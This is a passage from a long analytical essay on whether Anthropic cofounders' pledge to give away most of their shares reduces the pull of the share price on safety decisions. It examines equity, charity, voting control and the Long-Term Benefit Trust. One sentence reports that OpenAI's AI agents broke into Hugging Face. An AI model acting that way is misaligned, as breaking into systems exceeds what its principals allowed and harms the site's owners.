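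The employee replied that equity did not affect their decisions very much, and that the good they could do with the money was worth the remaining bias. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity, the most that Anthropic would match, and they expected to donate most of the rest. The decision to pledge had felt easy. They could not recall ever thinking about their equity when they argued inside the company for steps that would cost it money. They added that if the value of their equity really influenced their decisions, they would be working much harder to reduce their taxes.

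The employee conceded that money promised to charity is still a source of bias, but thought their own shares added almost nothing to it, because colleagues with similar values will give far more to similar causes. The employee would therefore have about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed without owning any shares. The same reasoning applies fairly well to the cofounders. One cofounder's pledge is about a twentieth of the $300 billion that Anthropic expects to go to the public good, so a cofounder who valued all those gifts equally would keep about 95% of the charitable incentive after giving up the shares. This makes any one person's holding look less important, but it also implies that the charitable incentive is large and hard to remove.

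Another participant objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so never consciously thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The employee agreed that outsiders could reasonably suspect this and said they did not expect to persuade them otherwise. The employee still believed that friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job distorted their judgment far more than the shares did. A further reply was that people should guard against those pressures too, rather than accept the financial one.

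The objection is strong. The employee's account may be sincere, but it is one person's report of their own thinking, and people may not notice this bias in themselves. The account also applies only partly to the cofounders, whose pledge is larger but not binding, and who have much more power over what Anthropic releases. Carlsmith himself granted that the conflict of interest is real and said it is especially serious for leaders, who have the most equity and influence. He decided to accept his shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about his role.

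### Holden Karnofsky's disclosure

Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, has been unusually open about his financial interest in Anthropic. He discussed it after announcing that he was moving from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, to a think tank to work on AI risk. In the comments on his *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, a reader guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it.

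Karnofsky answered that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away." His wife had no immediate plan to part with all her equity. He wrote that this was her decision and that the shares carried voting rights that mattered for how Anthropic was run. He also doubted that selling or donating them would make much difference, because he would still be married to the company's president and could not claim to be impartial.

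The point about voting rights is now much weaker, because Daniela Amodei can give away nearly all her shares and keep her place in the Founder LLC. The point about marriage still holds, and it applies even more strongly to the cofounders, because if a president's husband would remain partial without the shares, the president would too.

Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believed that the measures he advocates would almost always lower the value of the equity he is exposed to, if they affected it at all. People are right to give more weight to someone who argues against their own financial interest. But a person could sincerely support rules that cost Anthropic a little and still, because of the shares, find reasons to doubt rules that would cost it a lot. Safety rules also might not lower Anthropic's value, since they might burden less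 careful competitors more. Karnofsky said he did not expect everyone to agree with him or to feel reassured.

In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, again speaking only for himself, he said that if he ran an AI company, he would want no part in developing an AI that could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision on whether to stop would depend on what a pause could achieve, such as persuading governments or other companies to act. He called this an inherently difficult political judgment, and it leaves plenty of room for unnoticed bias.

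### What the cofounders have said about money

Dario Amodei has spoken about money mostly in connection with his staff. When Meta was trying to hire them in 2025, he said Anthropic had "refused to compromise our principles" because it was confident that its people believed in the mission (Fortune, 2025). But a year later he had become worried that the company's enormous financial incentives would make it harder to keep employees who were committed to that mission, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Interviewers had begun asking job candidates how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, and one admitted that they would not be happy.

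The question Anthropic asks recruits could also be put to the cofounders. By asking it, Anthropic acknowledges that the value of someone's shares might affect how they feel about a safety decision. The cofounders may be less vulnerable to this influence than a new engineer who needs to buy a house, but they also have far more to lose.

Daniela Amodei has come closest to discussing the conflict directly. In an interview before the listing, she said that Anthropic might make choices that seem to conflict with "just the pure commercial interests of the business," and that it would be open with investors about them (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*). On the day of the listing, she again stressed the company's "safety-first" culture. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found less candor in the S-1. He concluded that the company was "downplaying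 their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound as much like a normal business as possible (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

In the same interview, Daniela Amodei said that philanthropy was built into how the cofounders think Anthropic should be run. But Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, the think tank that reviewed the Giving Pledge, told Gamboa that AI companies cannot be responsible for regulating themselves or defining their own altruistic duties, and that the public has to decide both.

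No cofounder says in these statements that the pledge is meant to protect safety decisions from the share price. Dario Amodei presents it as a response to inequality, and his sister presents it as part of the company's commitment to philanthropy. Moskovitz and Tuna, by contrast, said they parted with their stake to avoid profiting personally. The cofounders' reasons don't change how much private wealth they would lose if the price fell, but they matter to anyone who treats the pledge as a signal about safety, because the cofounders have not described it as one.

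## The case that the pledge leaves the pull in place

The simplest argument that the pledge changes little is that a cofounder has reason to want a high Anthropic share price whether or not they keep the pledge. A higher price increases the amount they can give away or keep for themselves.

Each $1 rise in the share price adds $237 million to a cofounder's stake. Under the pledge, about $190 million of that would go to charity and the cofounder would keep $47 million. The pledge weakens the pull of a higher valuation only if the cofounder cares less about the $190 million because it will go to charity. Someone who chose to give away four fifths of their fortune presumably cares a good deal about the causes it will fund.

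The cofounders may even care more about the causes they plan to fund than about further private wealth. A person with several billion dollars has little left to buy, but another gift to a good health charity can still save lives. For a cofounder who never expected to spend more than the first billion, the pledge gives the rest an urgent use, and so could make the share price matter more.

The reply that no sensible donor would risk a catastrophe to make larger gifts works only if the donor believes that the decision at hand adds risk. A cofounder may think that releasing a model makes the world safer by keeping a careful company in the lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange in which Dario Amodei argued along these lines, telling a critic that Anthropic's efforts to raise the industry's standards work far better if the company is at the frontier.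 Someone who believes this sees no added risk to weigh against the gifts, so the gifts become one more reason to release the model.

A good purpose can also make a doubtful decision easier to defend. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, one cofounder's planned gift would shrink by about $800 million at the listing price, enough to save 160,000 lives at $5,000 each. The number of deaths the delay might prevent is much harder to estimate, so it is easier to discount. In some experiments, people cheated more readily when somebody else benefited. Sam Bankman-Fried, who planned to give away most of his fortune, committed fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

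The cofounders can withdraw the pledge, so they never have to decide whether they want a high share price for charity or for themselves. One of them could want it for charity in 2027 and decide in 2035 to keep more of the money. Until they make large gifts, they will keep making safety decisions while owning their whole stakes.

### Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting Anthropic shares. In 2024, Scholl had proposed that AI companies use cash to pay the people who judge risk.

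Scholl noted that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a model is safe to build or release, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so almost everyone responsible for warning of danger would risk losing a great deal of money by doing so. Paying them in cash would remove that risk. Scholl thought humanity might need to get basics like this right even if making AI safe turned out to be easy.

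One commenter still favored cash but offered what they considered the best objection to it. An evaluator who owns equity and raises the alarm anyway gives something up, so others have more reason to believe the warning. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone they see as one of their own than to a separate group with its own pay scheme. Someone replied that a company should estimate risk objectively and then take steps it set in advance, and that if the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, the system has already failed. The commenter agreed with this as an ideal but did not expect AI companies to reach it.

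The objection has some force, since leaving before his equity vested made Jacob Coxon's resignation more striking. But while equity makes a warning more credible, it also gives people a reason to stay quiet, and outsiders can't tell how many have done so.

Other commenters worried about the cost. One estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of a thousand such people would cost about $600 million a year. Only a small fraction of them evaluate risk, and replacing the equity of a hundred evaluators would cost about $60 million a year, less than 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Cost is therefore a weak objection for Anthropic today, though it may have been a stronger one for a younger company.

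Deciding whom the rule should cover is harder. The obvious candidates are safety staff and company leaders, but one commenter would have felt more comfortable if no technical or policy employee held equity. A company would have to define exactly who makes the decision about a model, and employees might be reluctant to move into a job that meant giving up their shares.

Scholl's proposal would do little about the cofounders' stakes. Anthropic could pay all its testers in cash, but under its 2024 rules their reports went to Dario Amodei and Kaplan for a final decision. Those two already own their shares, so changing how the company pays them would not reduce their stakes. They would have to part with the shares, which they have pledged to do but without a set schedule.

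### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith admitted in his reply to Scholl that the conflict of interest is real, above all for leaders. He wrote that people at AI companies who influence the balance between safety and commercial success lose money when they choose safety, and could lose a lot if the company dropped out of the race.

Carlsmith distinguished two ways equity could do harm. It could bias someone's judgment, for instance when they interpret a safety test. It could also make the best outcome for a shareholder differ from the best outcome for the world, even if the shareholder judged every fact correctly. The pledge does not clearly prevent either. A donor can misread a safety test because their planned gifts depend on the result, and a decision that is good for the donor's favorite charities can be bad for everyone else.

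He accepted that refusing equity would solve much of the problem, though an employee on a cash salary might still avoid annoying the people who pay it. But he did not want to turn down so much money casually, citing security, freedom to change careers, help for his family and perhaps children, and the good he could do by giving. He guessed that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good, should be glad that various Anthropic employees accepted equity. He included some of the company's leaders, but said it depended on how much they gave and to whom.

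Carlsmith's reply shows how an intention to give can help keep a conflict of interest in place. He named donations among his reasons for accepting the shares, though he acknowledged that they might distort his decisions. The cofounders have far more to give, so the same reason is much stronger for them. His reasoning is still defensible, since the money could do enormous good and he was willing to give up the shares later if the balance changed.

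He was also unsure which general rule would be best. If safety staff had to accept much lower pay, strong researchers who care about both safety and money might choose to work on making models more powerful instead. Scholl's proposal need not lower anyone's pay at the time of the award, but it would remove the chance of later gains. Anthropic's share price rose more than tenfold between March 2025 and the listing, so evaluators paid in cash would have ended up far less wealthy than their colleagues.

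### The Public Benefit Fund and the employee match

Anthropic's own giving also depends on its share price. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published a month before the listing, the board may add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund's original 846.8 million shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price of $83. Canelakes calculates that this would put the first increase near $124.50 a share. In early December the price came within $1.32 of that level.

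At $124.50 a share, another 2% of the company would be about 360 million shares, worth $45 billion. The Fund's original shares would have risen from $70 billion at the listing to $105 billion, and the new ones would bring the total to $150 billion. A 50% rise in the share price could therefore more than double the Fund's value. The board can decline to add the shares, and it could presumably also give more without waiting for the price to rise.

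Shareholders bear the cost of this generosity. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes a non-cash expense that Anthropic disclosed to prospective investors before the listing. The cofounders own about a tenth of the company, so they bear about a tenth of the cost. That reduces their private wealth, but they and the Fund both gain from a high share price.

Anthropic set up the Fund as a wholly owned limited liability company rather than a charity so that it could give in different ways, such as donating to nonprofits or paying particular groups of people directly. It has ruled out using the Fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. But three days after the announcement it had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).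 In late November it was still promising details in the coming months. Unless Anthropic gives outsiders control of the Fund, a group that applies to it will in effect be asking Anthropic for money.

The company also matches the shares that employees pledge to charity. The match is three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees, Canelakes reports. Pollard adds that Anthropic pays the match in a separate class of stock, Class N.

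The match can greatly increase an employee's charitable interest in the share price. Suppose someone with 1,000 shares pledges 500 and receives the three-to-one match. They keep 500 shares, and charity gets 2,000. If they care as much about the charity's money as their own, a $1 rise in the share price is now worth $2,500 to them, up from $1,000 before the pledge.

TechCrunch valued the Fund, the employees' pledges and the match at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. That estimate leaves out the cofounders' pledge. The table includes it and applies the same share counts to two other prices.

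| | At $83 (listing) | At $95 | At $119.68 (early December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $80 billion | $101 billion |
| Employees' pledged shares | $20 billion | $23 billion | $29 billion |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | $53 billion | $67 billion |
| TechCrunch's total | $136 billion | $156 billion | $197 billion |
| Cofounders' pledge | $110 billion | $126 billion | $159 billion |
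| Everything together | $246 billion | $282 billion | $356 billion |

The full amount at the listing price is about 16% of the company, somewhat below Anthropic's own figure of 20%. TechCrunch had to estimate the employees' part, which may explain the gap. Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $3 billion to the total. Between the late November low and the early December close, expected gifts grew by roughly $136 billion, more than a fifth of what Americans gave to charity in 2025.

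### Charities that plan around AI valuations

Some charities are already preparing. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has built up a supply chain for the phones its recipients need, Pollard reports. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for this kind of work. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicts AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

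Most of these charities have no say in whether Anthropic releases a model, and nothing suggests they would try to influence the decision. But the cofounders know people whose plans depend on the money. Daniela Amodei, for example, appears to sit on GiveWell's board, based on its published meeting records. A cofounder considering a long pause would know it might shrink the budgets of organizations they admire.

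The charities are cautious, partly because many remember FTX, whose collapse in 2022 wiped out grants its foundation had promised. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. A charity that has not yet spent the pledged money has less to lose if Anthropic's share price falls.

Giving shares away can also pass the conflict of interest on to the recipient. When Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, they gave up their own chance to profit, but the nonprofit now gains if the share price rises. That could matter a lot if the nonprofit funds groups that judge AI companies, though it matters little for grants to fund vaccines.

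### Whether hope of gifts softens criticism

The cofounders might face less resistance to a risky decision if the groups that usually criticize AI companies were hoping for Anthropic money. Critics of the expected giving think this could happen without anyone making a threat. Donors choose groups whose work they like, those groups grow, and others notice what gets funded. A donor who works at Anthropic would rather fund research on making models safer, or tests that inform the company's own policy, than a campaign to halt its research.

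Stan writes that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations." Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant is weak evidence about Anthropic, because Coefficient's largest backer, Moskovitz, made his fortune at Facebook. The concern is about the next round of funding, much of which would come from people who own Anthropic shares.

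Anthropic has recognized part of this problem. The February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But according to Transformer, Karnofsky, who led work on that version, wrote that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might act as reviewers. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares may still hope for a large donation from someone who does.

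Groups that might receive such gifts have different rules about accepting them. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, from their executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from employees of those companies. The lack of a policy does not show that a group has taken such money or would change its conclusions to get it.

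Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. PauseAI US campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, so it is the kind of group that critics expect to miss out on funding. But a funder can turn down a group for many reasons, including doubts about its tactics, and Elmore's accusation alone doesn't establish which reason applied.

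Gifts can also damage a group's reputation without changing its work. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that opponents could portray recipients as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders." Something close to this happened in September 2026, when Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of the company back organizations warning about AI. Crozier's complaint is almost the opposite of Elmore's, since it concerns groups that are outspoken about the dangers of AI. Both could be partly right, because general warnings about AI do little harm to a company known for caution, and may help it, whereas calls to stop Anthropic in particular threaten its value.

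### Other donors and the evidence from 2026

There are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic money will silence the company's critics. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and they are unlikely to agree on everything. Many will give to global health or animal welfare, where their views on Anthropic hardly matter. Governments and older foundations also fund work on AI safety. In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation provided more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so thousands of new donors could make the field less dependent on any one source.

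But many donors add little variety if they think alike. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion among effective altruists about how to prepare for the money, raises the concern that gifts from Anthropic staff will reflect similar opinions, most obviously a favorable view of Anthropic. Many of these donors may also rely on the same few advisers. In November 2025, Coefficient had only three grant investigators on its technical AI safety team, in a year when it directed more than $140 million to technical AI safety.

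AI company employees might also fund their own employer's critics. The best evidence comes from OpenAI. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees made political donations that went against their leadership's position and matched Anthropic's. That shows staff can oppose their bosses with their own money, but not that Anthropic's staff will. By March 2026, Anthropic's staff had given about $401,000 to four candidates who support AI safety rules, according to Transformer. Anthropic was backing the same cause, with gifts to the advocacy group Public First Action that Canelakes puts at $40 million for the year. Because the staff donations agree with company policy, they are little evidence of independence from the company.

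Public criticism remained harsh as the listing approached. In October 2026, around the time Anthropic announced the Fund, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine objections to the company's conduct. He accused it of abandoning its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough, and of proposing a federal law that would override significant parts of state AI laws. In a long reply, Amodei accepted that Anthropic had made some mistakes, defended its overall record and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of its size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day."

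METR also questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report that month, though it agreed that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz notes. METR turns down money from the company and its executives, so its criticism is better evidence that such a rule can work than that recipients stay independent. Transformer is a more telling case because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, stands to handle some of the new money, yet it published one of the most detailed accounts of these conflicts of interest.

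These examples show that critics have not all gone silent, but some may have softened their criticism. People who decide not to publish a criticism leave no trace, and most Anthropic employees could not yet give away the bulk of their shares in 2026. One critic in the effective altruism movement proposed a test. If the concern is justified, then by 2031 money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should have grown more slowly than the rest. The critic acknowledged that slow growth could have other causes, but the test would at least cover groups that went without money as well as those that spoke up.

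## The case that control and rivalry pull harder than money

A cofounder who gave away every Anthropic share would still want the company to build the most capable models, retain its staff, keep up with OpenAI and Google, and pay its suppliers. A high valuation helps with all of these. People who stress these motives think the pledge addresses a minor source of bias.

The Anthropic employee who defended holding equity came close to this view by blaming social pressures more than shares. OpenAI provides some outside evidence. Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and he seems to have had only a small indirect interest through an investment fund. OpenAI still moved fast enough under him that the head of one of its safety teams resigned a year later, complaining that products had taken priority over safety. Altman may have expected to receive shares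 eventually, so money could have played some part, but his case shows that a chief executive can be in a hurry without a $20 billion stake.

### Motives that would outlast the shares

The most important of these motives is probably the wish to stay at the frontier, where Dario Amodei thinks Anthropic has the most influence on its industry. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's S-1 is "closing the loop," which means using AI to build better AI, and the company claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to keep training models no matter how much they own. The S-1 is imperfect evidence of the cofounders' beliefs, because lawyers fill such documents with warnings about competition.

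Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will adopt the other "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the rest of the industry does too. This condition fits rivalry somewhat better than greed. A slowdown that bound every company would preserve Anthropic's position among them but delay the future revenue that supports its share price, so a cofounder who cared mainly about the share price would have reason to dislike it. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026) reports that Amodei was among the first AI executives to call for a slowdown. Calling for one requires little sacrifice while it remains unlikely, so this is only modest evidence about his motives.

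Loyalty to colleagues also gives the cofounders a reason to protect the share price. Delaying a model could cost thousands of stockholding colleagues money, and some of them might leave for a rival.

OpenAI's board came under such pressure in November 2023. After it fired Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (*Fortune*, 2026). Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. *Fortune* attributes the firing partly to safety concerns, but an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The outside directors gave in even though they owned no OpenAI shares. Money was still involved, because the pressure came from employees, many of whom were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

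Status is harder to assess. The head of a leading AI company meets presidents and helps shape national policy, and would probably have fewer such opportunities if the company fell behind. Nobody has measured how much status matters to the seven cofounders, and they may not know either.

### How seven people control the general vote

The pledge does not reduce the cofounders' control of shareholder votes, because that control no longer depends on how many shares they own. Anthropic's leaders had no extra voting power until the listing. The company created that power to help shield them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

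The Founder LLC holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each but together carry the other 49.9%. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' majority. The general vote decides most shareholder resolutions and elects three of the seven directors.

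Each cofounder has one vote in the LLC, and the majority decides. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven can therefore control the Class F share. If they cannot reach a majority, perhaps because someone abstains, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the LLC for 90 days.

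Members need to keep only 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing, so they can make very large gifts without losing their votes in the LLC. The table shows this for a holding of 237 million shares.

| | Before any gift | After giving away 80% | After giving away 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares kept | 237 million | 47.4 million | 4.7 million |
| Value at $83 | $19.7 billion | $3.9 billion | $390 million |
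| Votes inside the Founder LLC | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| The LLC's share of the general vote | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

A cofounder who fulfilled the pledge would still own ten times as many shares as the rule requires. Donating the shares would mean giving up some Class A votes, but a whole stake of 237 million shares carries only about 1% of the general vote if about 12 billion of Anthropic's 18 billion shares are Class A. A donor may also keep the votes on donated shares, as Dario Amodei did with those he moved to donor-advised funds.

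If the cofounders care mainly about control, they have pledged to give up something they value less. But the 2% rule also makes the pledge easier to keep. Without the Class F share, each large gift would have reduced their control of the company, and they could have cited this as a reason to delay giving.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects the other four directors through its Class T share. That share has no claim on profits and does not expire. Zinner notes that one of the four seats needs an additional approval. Together, the trust and the Founder LLC can fill the whole board without votes from public shareholders.

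When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July, Anthropic (2026) said trustees hold no equity. The other trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was vacant at the listing. Anthropic wants the trust to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four built a career in it. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

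The trust has no shares, but it still has ties to the cofounders. They helped choose the first trustees, according to Stokel-Walker. Trustees now choose their own successors but must first notify a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

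The trust also has only indirect influence over particular models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the S-1 the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise, and they can replace directors, who supervise the executives. A trustee who thought a model too dangerous to release would therefore have to persuade the board to act in time. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier has seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that executives defer to the board on a risky release. At OpenAI, by contrast, a safety committee has explicit authority to halt such a release.

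Vacancies can weaken the trust further. In early October, one of its four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. By leaving the seat unfilled, the trustees had given up their majority, since the board then had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The rules then in force generally gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

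### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The filing's description of Anthropic's share classes is consistent with this. The company was to issue Class E stock to employees other than the cofounders, with a vote only on "certain limited matters," which Popular AI describes as specified protections. The founders apparently need the employees' vote as well as the Class F share to strip the trust of its powers.

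This seems to be a new version of an older provision. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Loops found no such power in the company's September 2026 charter, which required the trust's agreement to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. Loops inferred that the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not then published.

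How easily the founders could use the override depends heavily on how large a majority of employees they need, and Mowshowitz's summary doesn't give a figure. During a crisis, a popular chief executive could probably win half the votes cast, but a determined minority of safety researchers could block the change if the threshold were 80% or 90%.

Employees may be a check, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission and some would resist an attempt to weaken the trust. But they also own shares, admire their leaders and want the company to succeed. OpenAI's staff had similar ties in 2023, and they sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive against the board. Only the trustees are supposed to own no stock, and two groups of stockholders can combine to overrule them.

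### Why Anthropic needs a high valuation

Training and running large models takes enormous computing power, which Anthropic orders years ahead. Zinner puts the company's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. At that rate, it would take in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due, and it also has to cover salaries and other costs.

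A high share price lets Anthropic raise money by selling less of the company. Anthropic (2026) reported selling about 1.42 billion new shares, or about 8% of the company, in the listing and a private sale alongside it, for nearly $118 billion before fees. At a fifth of the price, it would have had to sell about 7.1 billion shares, or 30% of the company, to raise the same amount. Even a cofounder who owned no shares would have reason to prefer the higher price, because selling so much stock would leave less for paying staff and for future fundraising.

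For now, though, Anthropic has plenty of cash. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, counts $112 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of June, plus $19 billion in short-term investments. The listing added about $117 billion after fees. Allowing for some spending in between, that could cover roughly three years of commitments at the coming year's rate, even without revenue. A delay of several months would not bankrupt the company, so it would be hard to believe the cofounders if they said in 2027 that they could not afford one.

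The pressure comes later, when the rest of the $900 billion falls due. Anthropic can pay it only if revenue grows very quickly or investors keep funding the company, and both probably require new models. The contracts would make a pause of two or three years far harder for the cofounders than one of two or three months. They would still be under pressure to release models even if all seven had given their shares away.

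Several suppliers are also shareholders. Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought the $26 billion of stock in the private sale. Their new shares have no general vote, and neither do those of Amazon, which owns about 14.6% of the company. But suppliers' contracts give them rights, including some over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. AMD, for example, had agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic installed its chips. It paid half up front in November, and the rest still depends on further installations. Zinner cautions that suppliers with such rights haven't necessarily used them to pressure the company.

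Some of these suppliers also compete with Anthropic. Google sells it computing power, owns about 13.4% of its stock and develops the rival Gemini models. The Founder LLC prevents shareholders from outvoting the cofounders, but the cofounders still need suppliers, customers and staff to be willing to work with them.

### The case that control protects safety

The same voting power could also make caution easier. Investors in an ordinary listed company might campaign to replace the board if the chief executive held back a profitable product for six months. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot elect a director over the founders' objection. If the seven founders decide that a model needs more testing, they can delay its release and keep their jobs even if the share price falls, provided the board supports them.

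Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also helps, because directors who must weigh more than shareholders' interests can defend a costly delay as part of their duty. But the law does little to force them to be cautious. Only shareholders, not people harmed by a model, can sue over how directors balance these interests. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Delaware law also generally does not treat a director's share ownership as a conflict of interest in itself when making these decisions.

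On this view, the pledge complements the Class F share, because a cofounder who gave away 98% would have little money at stake and the same vote as before. Some corporate law specialists distrust that combination. Jesse Fried, a law professor, criticized the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, because its members could damage Unilever badly and were hard to remove. But a cofounder would need that freedom to harm shareholders in order to halt a valuable model for safety reasons.

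Mark Zuckerberg's record at Meta suggests how founders with voting control use such freedom. Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. Control let him keep spending billions on a technology he believed in, though he also cut 11,000 jobs that November. Anthropic's cofounders believe in both safety and building powerful AI, and their votes protect them equally well whichever they put first. They could vote down a shareholder resolution that demanded more caution.

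Founders with extra votes do not usually make shareholders poorer. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public in the US since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Successful companies can more easily demand unequal votes, so the votes may not have caused the better returns. But the figures don't suggest that controlling founders often sacrifice the share price for another goal.

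### What would separate protection from rivalry

Founders who use control to protect safety will often behave like founders who use it to stay ahead. Both can ignore a bad week for the stock, publish warnings about AI, and support rules that bind everyone. Their behavior should differ when a precaution would let a competitor overtake them.

The most informative case would be a model that was ready for sale while its safety test results were ambiguous and a rival was about to release something similar. If the cofounders held the model back for months, lost customers and accepted a lower share price, that would be strong evidence that control can protect safety. If they delayed only when they had a comfortable lead or competitors agreed to wait too, rivalry would be the better explanation. A delay caused by a chip shortage would not be evidence of their motives either way.

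If directors elected by the trust tried to stop a release and the founders asked employees to help overrule the trust, that would suggest the founders valued their own control more than an independent check on it, though they might sincerely believe the directors were wrong. The founders could instead give up the override, or ask for a rule that directors elected by the trust must approve every model before it goes on sale. Either step would reduce their control without reducing their shareholdings.

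## A calculation of the pull that remains after 80% is promised away

Much of the disagreement about the pledge is about how quickly private money loses its value to someone already rich, and how much that person cares about the gifts. A simple calculation, which leaves out control and rivalry, shows how each affects the pull of valuation.

Suppose a cofounder holds 240.6 million shares, Dario Amodei's total in the ownership table that Lichtenberg reported. The 3.4 million sold in the listing are too few to matter here. At $83 a share, the stake is worth about $20 billion. The cofounder is deciding whether to delay a model for more testing and expects a delay to cut the share price by 10%, to $74.70. The 10% is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since the shares rose by more than that in a single day in November. The stake would lose about $2 billion. If the cofounder keeps the pledge,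 $0.4 billion of that would come out of the fifth they keep and $1.6 billion out of the gifts.

### How much the private loss matters

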